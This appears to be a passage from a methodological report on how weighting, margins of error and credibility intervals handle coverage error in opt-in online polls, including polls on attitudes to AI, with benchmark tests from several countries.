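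A smaller experiment with the same Axios–Ipsos wave is more relevant to AI surveys. Of the wave's 995 respondents, 21 were offline members using equipment from Ipsos, and removing them raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point. The effect is small because few Americans are offline. By the coverage formula, it would be many times larger in a country where half of adults are offline.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Facebook survey's side, disputes the diagnosis. The data defect correlation is meant to measure faults in sampling, but researchers calculate it from the total error, so it also includes other mistakes, such as people misreporting whether they had the vaccine. A rising correlation also doesn't necessarily mean that the sample got worse, as Bradley and colleagues accept. The reply adds that the survey had goals other than exact national percentages.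 These are fair points about what caused the error, but the error was still 17 points, and the survey's organisers had published national percentages themselves.

The errors were larger in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys with the official vaccination register between May and September 2021. The international sister of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, overestimated the vaccination rate by 37 points on average. A survey by the polling firm CVoter, with a median of 2,700, overestimated it by 14 points. The Facebook survey's error was twice the American one, which is about what the coverage formula predicts for a country where many more adults can't be reached through Facebook, although other causes may have contributed.

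### How weighting works

The simplest form of weighting uses one trait. In a sample of 1,000 online adults from the invented country, 250 have less schooling and 750 have more, but the census shows equal numbers of each. The pollster counts each less-schooled respondent as 2 people and each more-schooled respondent as two-thirds of a person. Both groups now count as 500, so the estimate becomes the average of 58 and 74 percent, or 66 percent, which removes 4 of the 18 points of error.

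Raking extends this to several traits when the pollster knows the population totals for each trait but not for combinations of traits. Suppose the pollster also wants equal numbers of men and women, and the 1,000 respondents are 180 less-schooled men, 70 less-schooled women, 400 more-schooled men and 350 more-schooled women.

1. Weight by schooling, as before. The men now count as 627 people and the women as 373.
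2. Weight the result by sex, so that men and women each count as 500. This upsets the schooling totals, and the less schooled drop to 475.
3. Weight by schooling again, then by sex again. After this second round, every total is within about one person of its target.
4. Repeat until nothing changes noticeably.

If men and women with the same schooling hold the same views, correcting for the sample's excess of men leaves the estimate at 66 percent. *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence on Probability and Nonprobability* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2020) explains that a weighting variable reduces error only if it is related both to taking part and to the answers.

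Propensity weighting starts by estimating each person's chance of being in the sample. To do this, the pollster needs a reference survey, usually a large random sample, that asked some of the same questions.

1. Put the volunteers and the reference respondents into one dataset, with each reference respondent counting for the number of adults they represent.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts, from the shared questions, how likely a person with given traits is to be one of the volunteers.
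3. Weight each volunteer by the inverse of that probability.

In the invented country, the model would estimate that the sample includes 1 in 100,000 less-schooled adults and about 1 in 33,000 more-schooled adults. Each less-schooled respondent therefore counts three times as much as each more-schooled one, and the estimate is again 66 percent. With one trait, this method takes more work to reach the same answer. It becomes useful when there are many traits, some of which the census doesn't record, such as how quickly people take up new gadgets.

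Sample matching corrects for missing people before anyone answers a question. Doug Rivers of Stanford, who has served as YouGov's chief scientist, described a version of it in 2007.

1. Take the respondents to a high-quality random survey as a list of the kinds of people the sample should contain.
2. For each person on the list, search the panel for the member who is most similar in age, sex, schooling and whatever else is on file.
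3. Invite those members.

In the invented country, a matched sample of 1,000 would have 500 less-schooled and 500 more-schooled members. It would need no weights, and the result would be 66 percent. When the person on the list is an offline farmer with little schooling, the closest match in the panel is an online farmer with little schooling.

Instead of weighting individual respondents, multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) predicts how each demographic group in a country would answer, then averages those predictions according to each group's share of the population.

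1. Fit a model that predicts approval of AI from traits such as age, sex, schooling and region.
2. Divide the population into cells, one for each combination of traits, and use the model to estimate approval in every cell.
3. Average the cells, counting each in proportion to its share of the population.

Two sexes, six age groups, four levels of schooling and twenty regions make 960 cells, so a survey of 1,000 people averages about one respondent per cell. The "multilevel" part of the model pulls the estimate for a cell with few respondents towards the estimates for similar cells. The invented country has only two cells, at 58 and 74 percent, and the average is 66 percent. MRP requires a separate model for each question, while the other methods produce one set of weights or one sample for the whole questionnaire.

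Weighting can also make some respondents count far more than others, so that the result depends heavily on a few people. Meng shows that the middle term of the identity grows as the weights become more uneven. In the invented country it grows by about 15 percent, but weighting by schooling still reduces the error because it cuts the correlation by about a third. Worse weights could increase the error.

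The Melbourne team's Indian sample illustrates how uneven weights can get. To match the population on education, each of the roughly 130 respondents without a degree would have to count as nearly four people or more.

### Two conditions

All these methods arrived at 66 percent, and the truth is 52. The reason is that they all rely on the same assumptions. Cornesse and colleagues take a list of three requirements from Mercer and others. One is that the sample matches the population on the measured traits or that the pollster can adjust it until it does, and weighting takes care of that. The other two are conditions that the world has to meet:

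- Resemblance: people in the sample have the same views, on average, as people with the same weighting traits who are not in it.
- Inclusion: every group in the population has some chance of being in the sample.

In the invented country, the pollster who weights by schooling uses the 58 percent approval among less-schooled people online to represent all less-schooled people. But approval among the offline majority of that group is 35 percent, so the resemblance condition fails. Applying the coverage formula within each group gives the remaining error, which is 0.8 × 23 = 18.4 points for the less schooled and 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 points for the more schooled. The average is 14 points.

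Weighting by internet use as well as schooling doesn't solve the problem. It would put online and offline people with the same schooling in separate groups, so nobody would have to stand in for people with different views. But two of the four groups would have no one in the sample, so the inclusion condition would fail. Propensity weighting would require dividing by a probability of zero, and raking would have no offline respondents to count more heavily. A reference survey that includes offline people can show how many are missing, but it doesn't supply their opinions.

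People who are never online have no chance of being included in an online panel. If pollsters weight on internet use, they have no offline respondents to weight up. If they leave it out, the gap is hidden, because the published method statement will list age, sex, region and education, all of which match the census. People who are online but would never join a panel also have no chance of inclusion, and Brick thinks they outnumber those who are never online.

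Approval is 70 percent among online adults and 52 percent among all adults. The weighted figure, 66 percent, is what approval would be among online adults if they had the same levels of schooling as the whole country, and no such population exists. A pollster who wants to describe only people online, as YouGov does in Indonesia, should weight to the online population, which here leaves the 70 percent unchanged.

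Some organisations acknowledge biases that their weighting does not correct. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, recruits respondents through social media adverts for a survey that has gathered over 250,000 responses since 2020. In *Living and Working in the EU e-survey*, Eurofound explains that it weights by gender, age, education and employment because it knows its sample has too many workers, graduates and people aged 50 to 64. It adds that other biases, such as those caused by some people having no access to social media or no interest in surveys, "are unknown and remain uncorrected".

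### When the right variables are enough

Defenders of opt-in panels can accept all this and reply that the conditions need to hold only approximately. They can also point out that random-sample polls depend on one of these conditions too. Because few people respond, the pollster has to assume that respondents resemble non-respondents with the same traits. Bailey calls this "a big assumption" that both kinds of pollster make.

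The defenders' best argument is that the inclusion condition concerns groups of people who think alike, and being offline matters only if it goes with a difference in opinion that the weighting traits miss. Suppose that approval of AI in the invented country depends on schooling and on whether a person has a salaried job. Among the less schooled, 70 percent of people with a salaried job approve and 30 percent of the others do. Among the more schooled, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. Online people approve more often only because more of them have salaried jobs. Among the less schooled, 70 percent of online people and 12.5 percent of offline people have such jobs, and among the more schooled, 85 and 25 percent do. These figures reproduce the approval rates in the table exactly.

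The pollster now weights the online sample by schooling and job together. In the population, 24 percent of the less schooled have a salaried job, so the weighted approval in that group is 0.24 × 70 + 0.76 × 30, or 39.6 percent. Among the more schooled, 61 percent have a salaried job, and weighted approval is 64.4 percent. The average is 52 percent, which is correct even though the pollster interviewed no one offline. Both conditions hold, since each of the four groups has members online and their views match those of their offline counterparts.

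Weighting can repair coverage error if the pollster finds the traits that account for the gap. Brick similarly says that nonprobability samples may be appropriate where the researcher can model the outcome well from known data, or where the population hardly varies on the question. But the pollster also needs reliable population figures for those traits in combination. A census may count salaried jobs but will not measure curiosity about technology, which may matter more for opinions about chatbots. Cornesse and colleagues add that panel companies often treat their recruitment methods as trade secrets, so an outside researcher may not know which traits to look for. In most of the tests in their review that compared weighted results with known figures, weighting did not reduce the error sufficiently.

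A pollster also can't tell from an online sample alone whether weighting has worked. Imagine a second invented country where online people give the same answers, but offline people with salaried jobs are much more wary of AI than online people with salaried jobs. The pollster would collect the same data, apply the same weights and publish the same 52 percent, but the true figure might be 45 percent. The two countries differ only in what offline people think, so the pollster would have to interview some of them, by telephone or in person, to tell the countries apart.

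## What the reported margins of error mean

Published polls usually report a margin of error, such as "plus or minus 3 percentage points". For a random sample, this describes how far chance alone is likely to move the result. Suppose a pollster draws 1,000 adults at random, all of them answer, and 55 percent think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Another draw would pick different people and might produce 53 or 57 percent. Because the pollster knows everyone's chance of selection, they can use probability theory to estimate from one sample how widely such results would spread.

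The usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of respondents who gave the answer, as a fraction, and *n* is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. In about 95 of every 100 random samples, the result falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. With 1,000 respondents and an even split of opinion, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. An even split gives the widest margin, so pollsters often quote that figure for the whole questionnaire. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents, and the size of the country hardly affects it.

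The formula assumes a simple random sample with no weighting. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) explains that weighting and other features of a survey's design can raise the true margin substantially. The true margin is the formula's margin multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For weighting alone, pollsters commonly estimate the design effect with an approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish, which divides the standard deviation of the weights by their average, squares the result and adds 1.

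In the previous section's invented country, the pollster weighted 1,000 online adults by schooling, counting 250 of them as two people each and 750 as two-thirds of a person each. These weights give a design effect of 1.33, so the 1,000 answers are about as precise as 750 unweighted ones. The estimate is 66 percent with a margin of error of 3.4 points, or roughly 63 to 69 percent, but the true figure is 52 percent.

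The pollster calculated the interval correctly, but the formula uses only the number of respondents, their answers and their weights, so the 60 percent of adults who are offline don't affect it. If the pollster surveyed another 1,000 online adults every week for two years, nearly all the results would fall between 62 and 70 percent. Readers can therefore use the interval to tell which small differences to ignore, but it applies to online adults weighted by schooling, not to the whole country.

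### AAPOR's rules for opt-in samples

AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, at first firmly opposed margins of error for opt-in samples. Its 2010 task force called them "misleading" in a report by Baker and colleagues. Langer (2026) quoted the 2010 sentence in *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk at the association's annual conference, and argued that it still holds.

AAPOR has softened its position. In a second task force report, AAPOR (2013) accepted that inference from any survey relies to some extent on modelling assumptions, and concluded that users of nonprobability samples have a greater responsibility to explain theirs. In 2015 the association changed its code of ethics to let pollsters report measures of precision for such samples, provided they describe the model behind those measures. Its 2016 guidance on the rule covers four common approaches. The results for the invented country's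 66 percent are included here for comparison.

- **Resampling.** A computer draws hundreds of new samples from the survey's own respondents, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the estimate in each new sample and measures how much the estimates vary. Many survey statisticians prefer this approach because it can capture the variation that weighting adds. The margin is about 3.4 points.
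- **Bayesian credible intervals.** The pollster starts with a range of plausible values, updates it with the survey's answers, and reports the range that then has a 95 percent probability of containing the truth, if the model is right. Ipsos's version gives 3.5 points.
- **Taylor series linearization.** A weighted percentage is one sum divided by another, and both sums vary from sample to sample. This method replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation whose variance is easy to calculate. The margin is 3.5 points.
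- **The simple random sample formula.** The margin is 2.9 points without the design effect and 3.4 with it.

The four approaches give nearly the same margin of error, and the actual error of 14 points is at least four times as large as any of them. They agree because they all assume that weighting has already corrected any systematic difference between the sample and the population. AAPOR's sample wording for each approach has the pollster state that the interval assumes the weighted estimates are "approximately unbiased".

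According to a technical note to the guidance, resampling in particular may give intervals that are too narrow. If volunteers are more alike in their opinions than the population is, samples drawn from those volunteers will be too similar to one another. In the invented country, no new sample can include an offline farmer, because the original sample had none.

The sample wording also lets pollsters either link to a test of the survey against known figures or state that no analysis was conducted to validate the assumption. A pollster could therefore follow the 2016 guidance without any validation, as long as they disclosed that. AAPOR said at the time that such validation was "quite rare" for random and nonrandom samples alike.

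The current rule seems stricter. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), amended in June, reports of nonprobability surveys may include measures of precision only with a detailed description of how the pollster specified the model, validated its assumptions and calculated the measure. Pollsters who can't provide this must state that they used a nonprobability method, that they give no measure of precision, and how this may affect conclusions about the population. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure*, a checklist from July 2026, repeats the rule word for word. The requirement to validate assumptions isn't new, since Langer quotes the same sentence from the 2020 edition. Neither document explains what counts as validation, or whether a pollster may still report that there was none.

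Under the 2026 rules, pollsters who use a random sample must describe any part of the target population that their design doesn't cover. The corresponding item for opt-in samples calls for the sources of the respondents, such as the panel's supplier, but doesn't mention coverage. A company that surveys Nigeria through an online panel could thus complete that item without giving the share of Nigerians who are offline, which is the number readers would need most. A broader principle in the Code might fill this gap: researchers should claim only the precision that their sampling frames and methods warrant.

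### How Ipsos calculates a credibility interval

Ipsos uses the Bayesian approach. Its 2012 paper, *Credibility Intervals for Online Polling*, explains why an ordinary margin of error doesn't apply. Panel members choose to join, little is known about how they differ from other people, and the chance that a person without internet access will take part is "simply zero". For a yes-or-no question with *n* respondents, the paper calculates the interval as follows.

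1. Before looking at the data, treat every possible true percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a flat prior.
2. Assume that the number of people who answer yes follows a binomial distribution, as it would if each respondent were an independent random draw from the population.
3. Combine the prior with the answers. This gives a new distribution of plausible values, the posterior, which is centred almost exactly on the survey's own percentage.
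4. Find the range that contains 95 percent of the posterior when the answers split evenly, which is the widest case.
5. Widen that range to allow for weighting, using a standard design effect of 1.3.

The reported margin is 1.96 × 0.5 × √(1.3 / *n*), where *n* is the number of respondents. This formula reproduces all eight values in Ipsos's table, including 3.5 points for 1,000 respondents, 5.0 for 500 and 11.2 for 100. Without the 1.3, it is the ordinary margin of error for a random sample.

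The credibility interval is thus the same size as the margin of error but has a different interpretation. Under the Bayesian interpretation, there is a 95 percent chance that the true figure lies in the interval. The American pollster SurveyUSA (2017), which also uses a flat prior, describes this as a bet the pollster should be willing to make at odds of up to 19 to 1. In the invented country, the pollster would lose that bet because the true figure lies outside the interval.

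The second step of the calculation treats volunteers as if they were random draws. Ipsos justifies this by assuming "conditionally ignorable" sampling, which means that, after weighting, a person's likelihood of taking part is unrelated to the opinion being measured. This is another form of the resemblance condition from the previous section. To make the assumption more plausible, Ipsos combines several panels and other online sources, so that one source can fill the "holes" in another. This may well help with differences between panels, but no online source can reach people who are offline.

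The flat prior is also surprising, because the paper explains at some length that Bayesian methods can draw on past surveys, historical results and expert knowledge, and a flat prior includes none of these. The calculation also does not widen the interval for countries where most adults are offline.

In the AI Monitor, 70 percent of roughly 500 Malaysian respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. The 2012 table gives an interval of 65 to 75 percent for that result, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Malaysia and the 55 percent average. The interval can't show whether Malaysians who join panels view AI products more favorably than other Malaysians do.

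A fixed design effect of 1.3 can also be too small. In the Melbourne team's Indian sample, 87 percent of respondents had a degree. Weighting the sample to match the population's education levels would produce a design effect of at least 2.2, even if half of Indian adults were graduates. About 1,000 respondents would then give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 450 or fewer.

In its survey for Google, Ipsos calculated a design effect of 1.5 from the weights. It reports a credibility interval of 3.8 points for each of the 20 countries with opt-in samples, which is what the 2012 formula gives if 1.5 replaces 1.3. But the release then gives a second interval for the same survey, 5.3 points "adjusted for design effect", without showing the calculation. Somebody may have multiplied the standard 3.5 points, which already include a design effect, by 1.5. The release doesn't describe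 the underlying model or any test of its assumptions, although AAPOR's rule requires this.

The American part of that survey used a random sample and has a margin of error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for India and Nigeria. These similar margins mean only that chance variation is about equally large in all three results, though a reader could reasonably take them to mean that the results are about equally trustworthy.

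### The case for intervals based on models

Margins of error depend on assumptions too, though critics of credibility intervals sometimes write as if they didn't. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012), by the statisticians Robert Santos, Trent Buskirk and Andrew Gelman, urges the public not to rely on credibility intervals as it would on margins of error, but it rejects a simple ranking of the two. Random-sample polls also use weighting to make up for the people they miss, and if the weighting fails, the margin of error is wrong.

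The remaining difference is one of degree, but it is large. According to Cornesse and colleagues, statistical theory justifies confidence in random samples because of how researchers draw them, while conclusions from nonprobability samples, such as opt-in surveys, depend entirely on models. A poll with moderate nonresponse also depends partly on a model, but random selection still provides much of the justification for its results.

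Ipsos replied to the 2012 statement in *Our Brave New World*, calling the statement "fair, balanced, and agile" and promising to link to it from the company's polls. Ipsos defended the Bayesian approach as one possible way of drawing conclusions from nonrandom samples and wrote that it didn't have all the answers. In its 2012 paper, Ipsos also wrote that careful online polls had produced results similar to those of random telephone samples, and that researchers should report a measure of confidence whatever method they use.

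Models can also give accurate results. In one version of the invented country, approval of AI depended only on schooling and on having a salaried job, and weighting the online sample by both gave the correct figure of 52 percent. Those weights have a design effect of 2.5, so the margin of error is 4.9 points and the 95 percent interval, about 47 to 57, contains the true figure. Weighting by schooling alone gave a narrower interval, 63 to 69, that missed it. A narrow interval can therefore be a sign that the pollster has corrected too little.

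The second invented country would produce the same interval, but the true figure there, 45 percent, would fall outside it. The interval can be trusted only to the extent that online and offline people with the same traits think alike.

A Bayesian model could include doubt about that assumption. For example, a pollster who weights by schooling might expect the gap in favorability between offline and online people with the same schooling to average zero, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Since 60 percent of adults are offline, the estimate's standard deviation rises to about 9 points, and the 95 percent interval becomes 48 to 84, which contains 52. This is probably the best argument for the Bayesian approach, because the ordinary formula cannot include such a belief, though Ipsos's published Bayesian version doesn't include one either.

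Some survey organisations publish ordinary confidence intervals while admitting that the theory is shaky. COVID States, a US research project that surveyed people in all 50 states, calls confidence intervals for nonprobability samples "technically inappropriate" in its *Survey Methodology*, but says it uses them anyway because this is common practice. Langer found the same admission in the method statement of CHIP50, the project's successor. SurveyUSA warns that volunteers may differ from the population in ways that nobody can know or correct, but still prints an interval next to its results.

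AP VoteCast, a survey of the American electorate by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, combines random and opt-in samples. Before the 2024 election, AP-NORC (2024) acknowledged that statisticians do not agree on how to calculate margins of error for nonprobability samples, then listed margins of about 4 points for 1,000 interviews. It assumed that the opt-in sample was approximately unbiased after calibration, a form of weighting. The same acknowledgement appears in a footnote in the final method report, AP-NORC (2025).

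In one round of VoteCast, the margins were much wider in states where the survey interviewed only volunteers. An explainer published by iNFOnews.ca gives a margin of 11.5 points for voters in the 25 states with between 475 and 1,000 opt-in interviews and no random sample. In the 25 states that combined about 1,000 random interviews with 3,000 opt-in ones, it was 2.0 points. For the opt-in states, the simple formula would give 3.1 to 4.5 points and Ipsos's formula 3.5 to 5.1, so VoteCast's margin there covered much more than the chance variation in a simple random sample. The pollster's method alone can therefore change the published interval for an opt-in sample by a factor of two or more.

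### Worst-case bounds

A pollster can also calculate the range of possible national approval without assuming anything about the people who are missing. In the invented country, online adults who approve of AI make up 28 percent of all adults, and the survey has no data on the 60 percent who are offline. National approval is therefore 28 percent if no offline adults approve and 88 percent if they all do. These are the worst-case bounds, and the gap between them always equals the share of adults who are offline.

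Weighting by schooling doesn't narrow the bounds. Approval lies between 11.6 and 91.6 percent among less-schooled adults and between 44.4 and 84.4 percent among the more schooled. The two groups are equally large, so the overall bounds are the averages of these, again 28 and 88 percent. Weighting helps only if the pollster assumes something about how offline people's opinions relate to their schooling.

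The bounds are tight enough to be useful where few people are offline. If 70 percent of online adults approve and 7 percent of the population is offline, as in the average high-income country, the true figure is between 65 and 72 percent. If 68 percent are offline, as in the average low-income country, it is between 22 and 90 percent, so the online survey can't establish whether most people approve. Both ranges allow only for coverage error and assume that the panel represents online adults perfectly.

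### The total margin of error

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), the economists Dominitz and Manski turn bounds of this kind into a single published figure. They start from the mean squared error, which adds an estimate's variance, caused by chance, to the square of its bias, caused by systematic faults such as nonresponse. The total margin of error is the square root of the largest mean squared error possible given what the pollster knows. Dominitz and Manski also recommend publishing the midpoint of the bounds instead of the percentage among respondents, because the midpoint limits the error if nonrespondents turn out to be very different from respondents.

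When the pollster knows nothing about the missing people, the two quantities are as follows, where *r* is the share of people who would respond and *m* is the result among respondents:

estimate = *m* × *r* + ½ × (1 − *r*)

total margin of error = ½ × √(*r*² / *n* + (1 − *r*)²)

Only the first term under the square root shrinks as the sample grows. The main example is a New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 registered voters from the summer of 2024, before Joe Biden left the presidential race. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, so about 1.4 percent responded. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump. The result depends heavily on what the pollster assumes about the voters who did not respond.

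| Assumption about the voters who did not respond | Estimate for Trump | Plus or minus |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as respondents | 54.4% | 2.5 |
| Trump's support among them is 0 to 10 points lower | 49.5% | 5.1 |
| Between 30 and 70 percent of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 |
| Nothing is known about them | 50.1% | 49.3 |

The top row is the conventional margin of error, without the poll's design effect. It includes the usual multiplier of 1.96, which Dominitz and Manski leave out of the total margin of error, so the other rows would be almost twice as wide on the same scale. Even without that adjustment, assuming that Biden's supporters were somewhat less willing to respond doubles the margin and removes Trump's lead.

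Dominitz and Manski work out the mathematics for nonresponse in random samples and suggest extending it to coverage error. For the invented country, treating offline people as nonrespondents gives an estimate of 58 percent, plus or minus 30 points. If the pollster assumes that offline adults are between 0 and 40 points less favorable than online adults, the estimate happens to stay at 58 percent, but the margin shrinks to 12 points. The resulting range, 46 to 70 percent, includes the true figure of 52 percent.

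An opt-in panel also misses people who are online but never joined. The invented country's panel has 168,000 members out of 50 million adults, or about a third of 1 percent. If the pollster counted everyone outside the panel as a nonrespondent and assumed nothing about them, the result would be 50 percent, plus or minus 50.

Any range narrower than 0 to 100 percent depends on the pollster's judgment, and a range that wide is useless. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, whose study of election polls Dominitz and Manski discuss, think it may be impossible to build a useful general theory of errors that don't come from sampling. A company could also choose flattering assumptions to keep its published margin small. Conventional intervals have these problems too. An ordinary margin of error already assumes that, after weighting, the people the poll missed think exactly as the respondents do. The total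 margin of error requires the pollster to quantify that assumption, and a critic who finds it too optimistic can substitute another and recalculate.

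## Tests of opt-in surveys against known figures

Researchers can test an opt-in sample by asking about things governments already measure, such as employment, smoking and education, and measuring how far the answers fall from the official figures, known as benchmarks. No government measures how many of its citizens worry about AI, so researchers can't calculate the error of an AI survey directly.

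1. Choose questions that a census, an official record or a large face-to-face survey has already answered reliably.
2. Ask an opt-in sample the same questions, in the same words if possible. Better studies also ask a random sample at the same time.
3. Subtract each benchmark from the survey's figure, ignore the minus signs and take the average. The result is the average absolute error, in percentage points.
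4. Weight the answers and calculate the average again.

In Brazil, for example, 28.2 percent of people live in homes with five rooms, the most common size. An online sample there gave 25.1 percent, an error of 3.1 points. Ignoring whether each error is positive or negative keeps an overestimate on one question from cancelling an underestimate on another.

Average errors from different studies are not always comparable. Some teams count the error on every possible answer to a question, while others count only the answer most common in the population, which tends to produce a larger average because rare answers usually have small errors. Benchmarks also have faults. Some are years older than the surveys they test, and many come from in-person interviews, where people may answer differently than they would alone at a screen.

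### Countries where most people are online

The best-known recent test is Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023). Pew gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three panels that recruit members at random. The six surveys each had about 5,000 American respondents and took place in June and July 2021, according to *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), which uses the same data. Pew weighted the answers and compared them with 28 benchmarks on voting, health, work and family life.

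The opt-in samples had an average error of 5.8 points, and the random panels 2.6. Even the best opt-in sample, at 5.0 points, was much less accurate than the worst random panel, at 3.0. Some of the largest errors were on work and benefits, where the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who had received food stamps in the past year by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the past week by 12. All three opt-in samples were accurate on the candidates' shares of the 2020 presidential vote. That was one of the easiest questions in the study, though pollsters often cite election results as proof that their methods work. The random panels also erred consistently, overstating turnout in that election by 8 or 9 points.

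The opt-in errors averaged 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, but only 2.6 for people aged 65 and over. The random panels' least accurate groups had errors of 3.6 to 3.8 points. Pew Research Center attributes much of the difference to respondents who tick "yes" regardless of the truth and give a false age or ethnicity. Weighting cannot fix this, because it relies on people describing themselves correctly.

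Pew's result is typical of studies in wealthy countries. *Comparing Probability-Based Surveys and Nonprobability Online Panel Surveys in Australia* (Lavrakas, Pennay and colleagues, 2022) cites an international review of 23 comparisons of random and nonrandom samples. The review found random samples more accurate on topics including voting, health, shopping and sexual behaviour. Ten of the comparisons come from the United States and the rest from Europe, Canada and Australia, so none covers a country where a large share of adults are offline.

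In the Australian study, one of the 23, Lavrakas and colleagues asked five panel companies for a "nationally representative" survey of 600 people each. They let the companies choose their methods, to see what an ordinary client would get. They also ran three random-sample surveys in the same months of 2015. On 13 background characteristics, such as home ownership and citizenship, the weighted opt-in surveys did about as well as the random ones. On six questions about health and wellbeing, including smoking, private insurance and life satisfaction, the opt-in surveys' average errors ranged from 6.4 to 10.3 points before weighting, compared with 3.7 to 4.6 for the random samples.

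The panel with the most accurate background figures was the least accurate on health. This weakens the argument of companies that defend a sample by showing how closely it matches the census. Weighting raised the average error on the health questions in four of the five panels, in one case from 9.3 to 10.5 points.

Rohr, Silber and Felderer (2025), in *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates*, tested eight German surveys against official statistics and a high-quality face-to-face survey. The nonprobability surveys were clearly less accurate than the probability surveys on single percentages, but the difference was smaller for relationships between variables. Weighting improved the nonprobability surveys somewhat. Three of the surveys drew on the same online panel and still differed noticeably from one another, so a panel's past accuracy may not predict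 the accuracy of its next survey well.

*The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey* (2024) examines a 2022 U.S. election survey that combined several kinds of sample. It reports that three of the four nonprobability online samples understated the share of people who pay for internet access at home, which is 92.3 percent in official data, although one would expect online volunteers to overstate internet access. More of these respondents had access they didn't pay for. Weighting made the understatement worse.

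### Nine panel surveys in Latin America

Tests in countries with many people offline are rarer, and most are recent. The political scientists who searched for a random online sample in Latin America and found none also tested the kind of sample that panel companies there sell. In 2020 and 2021 they hired a well-regarded provider to run nine surveys in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. The company would not explain how it chose respondents from its panel. The researchers compared all nine samples with census data. Three of the surveys also included questions from official household surveys about things that change slowly, like the number of rooms in a home.

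The average error was about 8.7 points on both sets of questions, and for some surveys it was as high as 15. The average was nearly twice what an earlier American study found for opt-in samples with the same measure. The Latin American samples consistently had too many well-off people.

The researchers then weighted each sample by gender, age, education and region. The average error did not change statistically significantly, because weighting improved some surveys and made others worse. A likely reason is the shortage of panel members with little schooling. In some countries the panel had nobody in the lowest education category.

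The team also tried sample matching in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Unusually, the company shared background data on all its members, and the team matched members to a random list of people from the census. If a member didn't reply within a week, the team invited the next most similar one. Matching reduced the average error on the household-survey questions from 8.7 to 7.2 points. On census characteristics, the matched samples were no better than the company's own, with errors of 5.2 and 5.4 points.

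The improvement also required about six weeks of fieldwork instead of one or two, and some places on the list stayed empty because nobody similar enough would answer. The study covers only one provider, and others may do better. But the six countries are among the wealthier in Latin America, and the researchers expect larger errors in poorer countries.

### People who mistype web addresses

Soundararajan, Soubeiga and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Internet-Based Surveys Track Labor Market Indicators in Middle-Income Countries?*, tested a method that involves no panel. The survey company RIWI takes over abandoned or expired web addresses. When people land on one by mistyping an address or clicking a broken link, they see a short anonymous questionnaire instead of an error message. This method, which RIWI calls random domain intercept technology, is a form of river sampling. RIWI doesn't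 pay respondents, so the method avoids people who answer surveys for a living.

The World Bank team used data that RIWI collected in Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Sri Lanka and Türkiye in three rounds between December 2020 and August 2021. Each round had at least 1,000 completed questionnaires per country. In every country, the samples had too few women and older people and too many people with higher education. Most of these imbalances remained when the team compared the samples only with internet users in the official surveys. Self-selection among internet users therefore caused some of the imbalance, in addition to the exclusion of people who were offline.

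The team mainly tested the online surveys by comparing their estimates of the share of people in work with official labour surveys in five of the countries. The online estimates had an average relative error of 30 percent. For example, a survey that finds 65 percent of adults have jobs when the true figure is 50 percent has a relative error of 30 percent. The online estimates were fairly accurate in Türkiye, where internet use was highest, but considerably overstated employment in the other countries.

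Propensity weighting barely changed the average error, which was 29.8 percent before weighting and 30.0 percent after. Soundararajan and colleagues still report that weighting made employment estimates 18 percent less accurate, a figure they got by averaging the proportional change in error for each country and round. If weighting raised one country's error from 3 to 6 percent and reduced another's from 62 to 55, the average error would fall, but the average proportional change would be a large increase because the first error doubled. For employment, it is probably fairer to say that weighting did not improve accuracy than that it made accuracy worse.

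Weighting had mixed effects on other labour statistics. It raised the average error for the share of workers in formal jobs from 21 to 39 percent and lowered the error for self-employment from 210 to 167 percent, which is still too large to be useful. These figures come from only two or three countries and from fewer respondents.

The weights were also limited because, in every country except Sri Lanka, the statistical model compared RIWI's respondents only with the internet users in an official survey. At best, the weighted sample would resemble the online population, so the test would still find an error if offline people were less likely to have jobs. The study is therefore a good test of whether this kind of weighting is enough, but it doesn't test the best possible weights.

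### Facebook advertisements

A group of political scientists recruited volunteers through Facebook adverts and surveyed 1,528 people in Kenya, 5,168 in Mexico and 3,277 in Indonesia. Facebook normally shows an advert to whoever is cheapest to reach, so the researchers set up separate adverts for different combinations of region, sex and age, and spent more on groups that were slow to respond.

The Facebook samples still missed many people. In Indonesia, nobody responded from 67 of the 272 groups, most of them groups of people over 50. In Kenya, 49 of 66 groups fell short of their quotas. The samples in all three countries had too many educated people, and the Kenyan and Indonesian samples were also too young. This is partly because people who did not complete secondary school are severely underrepresented on Facebook, according to the company's user figures.

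Weighting the samples by gender, education, age and region brought them closer to the census. Gaps in age and education remained because the researchers capped the largest weights to stop a few unusual respondents from dominating the results. Without the cap, the samples would have matched the census almost perfectly on these traits. Weighting also reduced the excess of city dwellers in Kenya. It made little difference to religion, marital status or tribe, most of which were already close to the benchmarks.

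In Indonesia, the team also paid Dynata for a sample of 1,130 people. This comparison is especially relevant because Dynata supplied the respondents for the Melbourne study of attitudes to AI. The Dynata sample had even fewer people with little schooling than the Facebook sample, and it cost $5.75 per interview compared with $1.57. This is one sample in one country, but it suggests that a commercial panel can be less representative of the population than a sample recruited through carefully managed Facebook adverts.

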